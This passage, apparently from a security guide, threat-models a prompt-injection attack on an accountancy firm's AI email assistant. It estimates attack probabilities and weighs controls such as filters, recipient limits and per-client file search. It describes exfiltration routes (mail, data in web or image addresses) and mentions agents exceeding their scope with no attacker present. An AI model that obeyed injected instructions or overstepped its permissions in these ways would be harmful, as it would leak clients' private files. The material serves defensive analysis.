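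### Paths from untrusted text to harm

The firm can now trace the paths from entry points to tools. Dehghantanha recommends drawing such paths as a graph and noting what each step requires, because a control could break the path by blocking one of those requirements. A table is enough for an assistant this small.

| Path | What it requires | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email → file search → mail to the stranger | The mail tool accepts any recipient | Theft of client files |
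| Stranger's email → file search → web request | The web tool accepts any address | Theft of details from the files |
| Stranger's email → mail to clients | The assistant can start new conversations | Clients pay a criminal |
| Client's upload → file search → reply to that client | The search covers other clients' folders | One client reads another's file |
| Web page → answer to an employee | The employee doesn't check the answer | Wrong advice |
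| Employee's request → wrong attachment | Nobody checks the attachment | One client receives another's tax return |

The firm decides to examine the theft of client files by a stranger, because the harm would be serious and the attacker needs only the firm's email address. It assumes he can send about 15 emails before somebody notices and blocks him.

### An attack tree with illustrative probabilities

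The attacker has to complete three steps, and he has two ways to complete the last one:

```
A stranger obtains client files
  ALL of these:
  1. His emails enter the context window             0.80
  2. The model follows one of them in 15 attempts    0.20
  3. The files get out by AT LEAST ONE of these:
       3a. mail to the stranger                      0.90
       3b. data in a web address                     0.50
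```

Each number assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. The 20 per cent that fail at step 1 do so because the spam filter catches the emails or an employee ignores them. The figure for step 2 is the result for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Step 3 covers only technical obstacles, such as an attachment that is too large to send or a web address that holds too little text.

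Step 3 fails only if both routes fail, so if the two are independent, its probability is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.95
```

The chance of the whole attack is the product of the three steps:

```
0.80 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.152
```

A stranger who tries this attack therefore has about a 15 per cent chance of getting client files. The firm would still have to guess how often a stranger will try it.

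MATRA's rule takes the lowest probability among the three steps, using the easiest route for the third, so the same numbers would give 20 per cent. The two methods differ more when an attack has many steps. Five steps with a probability of 0.5 each give 3 per cent when multiplied and 50 per cent under MATRA's rule. Multiplying can underestimate the probability, because the steps may not be independent.

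### Recalculating after each change

Suppose a successful attack exposes all 500 clients and costs the firm $200,000. The firm considers switching to a more resistant model, adding a filter that blocks suspicious emails, or letting the assistant send mail only to known recipients. The last two rows of the table add controls the firm might not have considered at first.

| Change | What changes in the tree | Chance of theft | Cost of a theft | Expected cost per attacker |
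|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.2% | $200,000 | $30,400 |
| More resistant model | Step 2 falls from 0.20 to 0.02 | 1.5% | $200,000 | $3,040 |
| Filter, against copied attacks | Step 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.08 | 1.5% | $200,000 | $3,040 |
| Filter, against attacks adapted to it | Step 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.56 | 10.6% | $200,000 | $21,280 |
| Mail only to known recipients | Route 3a closes | 8.0% | $200,000 | $16,000 |
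| Known recipients and a fixed list of websites | Routes 3a and 3b close | 0% by these routes | None by these routes | $0 |
| File search limited to one client per task | Nothing | 15.2% | $5,000 | $760 |

The new model and the filter both make a theft less likely, and in this example they work equally well against someone who copies a known attack. The filter does much worse against an attacker who has practised on it, which reflects the gap Nasr and colleagues found between fixed and adaptive attacks. The new model's figure may also understate the risk. It matches Claude Opus 5's benchmark result within 15 attempts, and someone who rehearsed on that model might do better.

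Limiting recipients closes the mail route, but the chance of theft falls by only about half because the attacker can still use a web address. Van hamme and colleagues' sandbox had the same weakness. The firm has to close both routes to bring the estimated chance of theft to zero, and that estimate covers only the routes in the tree and assumes that the code enforcing both limits works.

Limiting the file search reduces the damage from a successful theft, which none of the three changes the firm first considered does. An employee has to choose a client before each task, and the assistant can then open only that client's folder. The stranger is as likely to succeed as before, but he gets one client's file instead of 500.

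Limiting the search also produces a lower expected cost than the other three changes combined. With the resistant model, the filter and the limit on recipients, an attacker who has adapted to the filter has a 0.6 per cent chance of success, and the expected cost is $1,120. The exact comparison depends on the guess that losing one client's file costs $5,000. But that guess could be quite far off before the new model looked better, because limiting the search cuts the cost of a theft by a factor of 40, while the new model cuts its likelihood by a factor of 10.

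### A client as the attacker

Limiting recipients does not stop an attacker who is one of the firm's own clients, because he is a known recipient. His chance of getting other clients' files stays at about 15 per cent. The same applies to a thief who controls a client's mail account.

Limiting the file search works better here than a rule that the assistant may attach only files belonging to the recipient. Under that rule, the assistant could still copy figures from another client's tax return into the text of its reply. If an employee chooses the sender's folder and the search covers only that folder, no other client's file can enter the context window through the search. The attacker might still get private messages from the inbox, so the mail tool needs a similar limit.

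These limits would make the assistant less useful. If it can write only to known recipients, an employee has to approve the address of each new enquirer. If it can search only one folder at a time, it can't list the clients who haven't sent their documents. The firm could provide a second assistant for such questions, with access to all the folders but no way to send anything out.

### What to record

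A threat model for the firm's website could describe the software and its connections and stay accurate until somebody changed them. The assistant's threat model also depends on facts that older models usually leave out:

- **The model and its settings.** The record should give the exact version, whether reasoning mode is on, and which of the supplier's safeguards apply. In this example, a different model changed the risk tenfold without any change to the tools.
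- **The sources of text.** For each source, the record should say who can write there.
- **The number of attempts.** If the firm could block the stranger after one email, it might use 0.03 for step 2, and the chance of theft would fall from 15 to about 2 per cent. A probability without a number of attempts is therefore hard to interpret.
- **The events that force a review.** The people who make these changes may not know that they affect security, so the record should name the events in advance.

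Leath and Huang think the biggest practical problem is that threat models go out of date. Developers add a tool, change the system prompt, install a plugin or switch on a new kind of memory, and the agent can soon do things that the original threat model didn't consider. For the accountancy firm, each event points to a part of the work that needs redoing:

| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the current one | Step 2, after repeating the firm's own tests |
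| New tool, such as one that sends calendar invitations | Step 3, because an invitation can carry data out |
| New data source, such as suppliers' invoices | The list of writers, and step 1 |
| Changed system prompt or tool description | Step 2 |
| Long-term memory | All the paths, because an attack can begin in one session and finish in another |
| Chat window that displays images | Step 3, because an image's address can carry data out |
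| New people with access to a shared folder | The list of writers |

Software can detect some of these events. TITO can compare the threats in a proposed code change with those in the existing code, report only the new ones, and block the change if a threat is serious enough. This would work well when a developer adds a tool. But TITO analyses code, so it wouldn't detect that the supplier had updated the model without changing its name, or that an employee had shared a folder with a client. The firm needs to ask its supplier for notice of model changes and check the folder permissions itself.

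### The agent as a source of harm

In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their scope with no attacker present, which is a reason to list the agent itself as a possible source of harm. OWASP's list includes rogue agents, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents whose actions conflict with their original purpose. But an agent can also do damage without being compromised. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that a system "working as designed" can still do things a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions are too broad or its limits unclear.

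For the accountancy firm, the simplest example is the assistant attaching the wrong client's tax return to a reply. A model that resists injection may be no better at choosing attachments, and there is no hostile text for a filter to detect. Limiting mail to known recipients doesn't help, because the recipient is also a client. Limiting the file search to one client helps, as long as the employee chooses the right client.
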